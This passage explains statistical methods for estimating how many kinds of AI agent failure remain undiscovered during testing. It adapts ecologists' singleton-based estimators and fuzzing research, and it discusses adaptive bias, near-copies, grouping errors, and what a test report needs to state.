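All these estimates of missing groups assume that each kind of failure is as likely to appear late in the search as early. A guided search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose later tests. Ecologists and software testers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

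Böhme ran AFL, a guided fuzzer, on six programs for 100 hours, ten times each. For four of the programs, the estimated total number of paths came within 10% of the 100-hour estimate within 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. Because this compares estimates with a later estimate, it mainly shows that they settled down. For libxml2, one of the two slower programs, the 48-hour estimates were too low. They implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but after 800 hours AFL had found an average of 10,846.

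Later studies were less favourable. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the chance of a discovery in guided fuzzing. A tester who relied on them might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. In week-long tests of 32 programs, Liyanage and colleagues found that the amount of code reached had clearly levelled off in only one. They also tested seven estimators of the total amount of reachable code. When the true total was unknown, fuzzers went on to reach more code than all seven had predicted.

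One proposed safeguard is to wait until f₁ has fallen to the level of f₂ before trusting the estimate, because guidance may have little left to add by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this on guided and unguided fuzzers and on artificial programs whose true totals are known. By this rule, it is too early to trust the estimates for either grouping of the 1,000 failures, since f₁ is 12 and f₂ is 5 in one grouping, and f₁ is 210 and f₂ is 40 in the other.

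The way a search looks for agent failures could make the estimates too low or too high. A search that keeps altering its worst failures will mostly find familiar ones, so the estimated chance of finding a new group will be low even if a different kind of task would expose many. If the search instead rewards variety, it avoids returning to groups it has found, so more of them remain singletons and both estimates may be too high.

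Testers can measure the error in their predictions as they go, which ecologists usually can't. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends comparing predictions with what the search then finds. At the coarse grain, the next 1,000 failures should add about eight new groups. If they add 25, the earlier estimates were too low. In one of Böhme's tests, the prediction made at 10 minutes was that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by 15 minutes, but it covered 83.3%. Predictions made after an hour or more were nearly all within a percentage point. Discoveries can still surge later, even after an accurate short-term prediction.

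Another option is to spend part of the budget on unguided tests and calculate the estimates from those alone. This satisfies the assumption but usually yields fewer failures, as in the navigation tests by Sorokin and colleagues.

### Near-copies of one failure

Suppose 400 of the 500 failures in the largest coarse group are slight variations on a single seed. They add almost no information, but they increase n. Removing them raises the chance of a new group from 1.2% to 2% and the effective number from 3.3 to 5.8. Chao's bound hardly changes, because it depends on the small groups.

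Following up rare failures distorts the bound more. Suppose follow-up tests like ProbeAgent's sibling tasks reproduce six of the 12 coarse singletons once each. Then f₁ falls to 6 and f₂ rises to 11. The chance of a new group falls to 0.6% and the bound drops from 54 to 42, so the search looks almost complete even though the follow-ups covered only weaknesses the tester already knew about. The tester should leave follow-ups out of the estimates.

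A more thorough solution is to run several independent searches from different seeds and count each group at most once per search, so that near-copies within a search no longer affect the estimate. Suppose 20 searches find 40 groups in total, of which 15 appear in exactly one search and nine in exactly two. Another search should find about 15/20, or 0.75, new groups on average. Chao2, a version of Chao's formula for this kind of data, gives a lower bound of about 52 groups in total.

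The tester can guide each search as much as they like, as long as no search uses results from another. But 20 searches are a small sample, and each has to be long enough to be useful. The estimate also applies only to more searches of the same length, since a longer search might reach weaknesses that none of the 20 could.

### False singletons

The estimates depend most on the failures that are hardest to group. Suppose a grouping method makes only one kind of mistake, which is to put 20 of the 1,000 failures in groups of their own when they belong in large groups. It is right 98% of the time. But the coarse grouping would now have 60 groups and 32 singletons, and the bound would be

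60 + 32² / (2 × 5) ≈ 162

instead of 54. An error that affects 2% of the failures has tripled the estimate.

Wrong merges have the opposite effect. If the method absorbs five of the 12 true singletons into larger groups, it reports 35 groups and a bound of about 40. The tester would conclude that about five groups are missing, when the data already contains the five that the method absorbed.

Ecologists make such mistakes too. Böhme cites a study in which even experts who judged whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time. Agent failures are probably no easier to match, since their causes often aren't visible in a transcript.

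The tester should therefore check the small groups by hand before calculating anything. For the coarse grouping, the tester would compare 12 singletons and five pairs with the groups most like them, which might take an afternoon. The fine grouping has 210 singletons, so the tester might check a random sample and correct f₁ for the errors found. The sample should also include some members of large groups, because checking only singletons would miss wrong merges.

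### What users will encounter

The 1.2% is the chance that the next failure found by the same search will belong to a new group. It doesn't measure the chance that a customer will run into a new problem, because customers' requests differ from the search's tests. A weakness that caused half of the search's failures may affect hardly any customers, and one that caused a single failure could affect hundreds a day.

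A search also can't find some weaknesses. Böhme compares this to a net, which can't catch anything smaller than its mesh. FLARE never changes a task's wording, so even if f₁/n falls to zero, it can't find a weakness that only a different wording would expose.

A developer needs a random sample of real runs, or of tasks that closely resemble them, to estimate what users will encounter. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the singleton method to deployed machine-learning systems. It estimates how often a system will face situations for which it has fewer than a chosen number of examples, rather than only situations it has never seen. This stricter standard is useful because one successful run in an unusual situation is little evidence that an agent can handle it.

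A tester who re-estimates the chance of a new failure after every batch, and stops as soon as it falls below 1%, will sometimes stop because of a lucky batch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The method assumes independent samples, so it suits random tests or real runs better than a guided search.

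### What a test report needs to state

Readers can't interpret "we found 40 weaknesses" without knowing how the testers grouped the failures and how they searched for them. A report could give this information for the coarse grouping in a short table.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule for sameness | Same mechanism, with examples of two failures merged and two kept apart |
| Amount of testing | 5,000 runs, 1,000 failures, at most one failure per run |
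| Groups found | 40, of which 12 have one failure and five have two |
| Largest groups | 500, 200 and 100 failures; effective number 3.3 |
| Search method | Guided, 20 independent searches, follow-up tests excluded |
| Check of the grouping | All singletons and pairs, and 50 members of larger groups, with the errors found |
| Chance of a new group | 1.2% per failure, 0.24% per run |
| Lower bound | 54 from single failures, 52 from whole searches |
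| Test of the estimate | New groups predicted and found in a further 1,000 failures |

The most important counts are the number of groups with exactly one failure and the number with exactly two, because readers can use them with the other counts to recalculate the estimates. Publishing the group assigned to each failure would be better, since another team could then merge or split groups and see how the results change.

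The report should also give results for a second grouping, broader or narrower than the first. If the chance of finding a new group is low in both, the tester has a stronger case for stopping. If it is 1.2% for broad groups and 21% for narrow ones, the search has probably found most of the broad kinds of mistake but not their varieties. Whether that is enough depends on how broad the repairs are. For example, a final check that a file was saved may also catch ways of failing to save that the search never found. Narrow fixes would leave those in place.

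Testers comparing two agents need to use the same grain and the same method of choosing tests for both. They should also avoid comparing a long search of one agent with a short search of the other. Ecologists often compare two habitats when the chance of finding a new species is equally low in both, instead of after equal numbers of sightings. Testers could do the same by continuing each search until f₁/n falls to, say, 5%, then comparing the number of groups found. An agent that rarely fails would need many more runs to reach that point, so testers should report its failure rate beside the number of groups.
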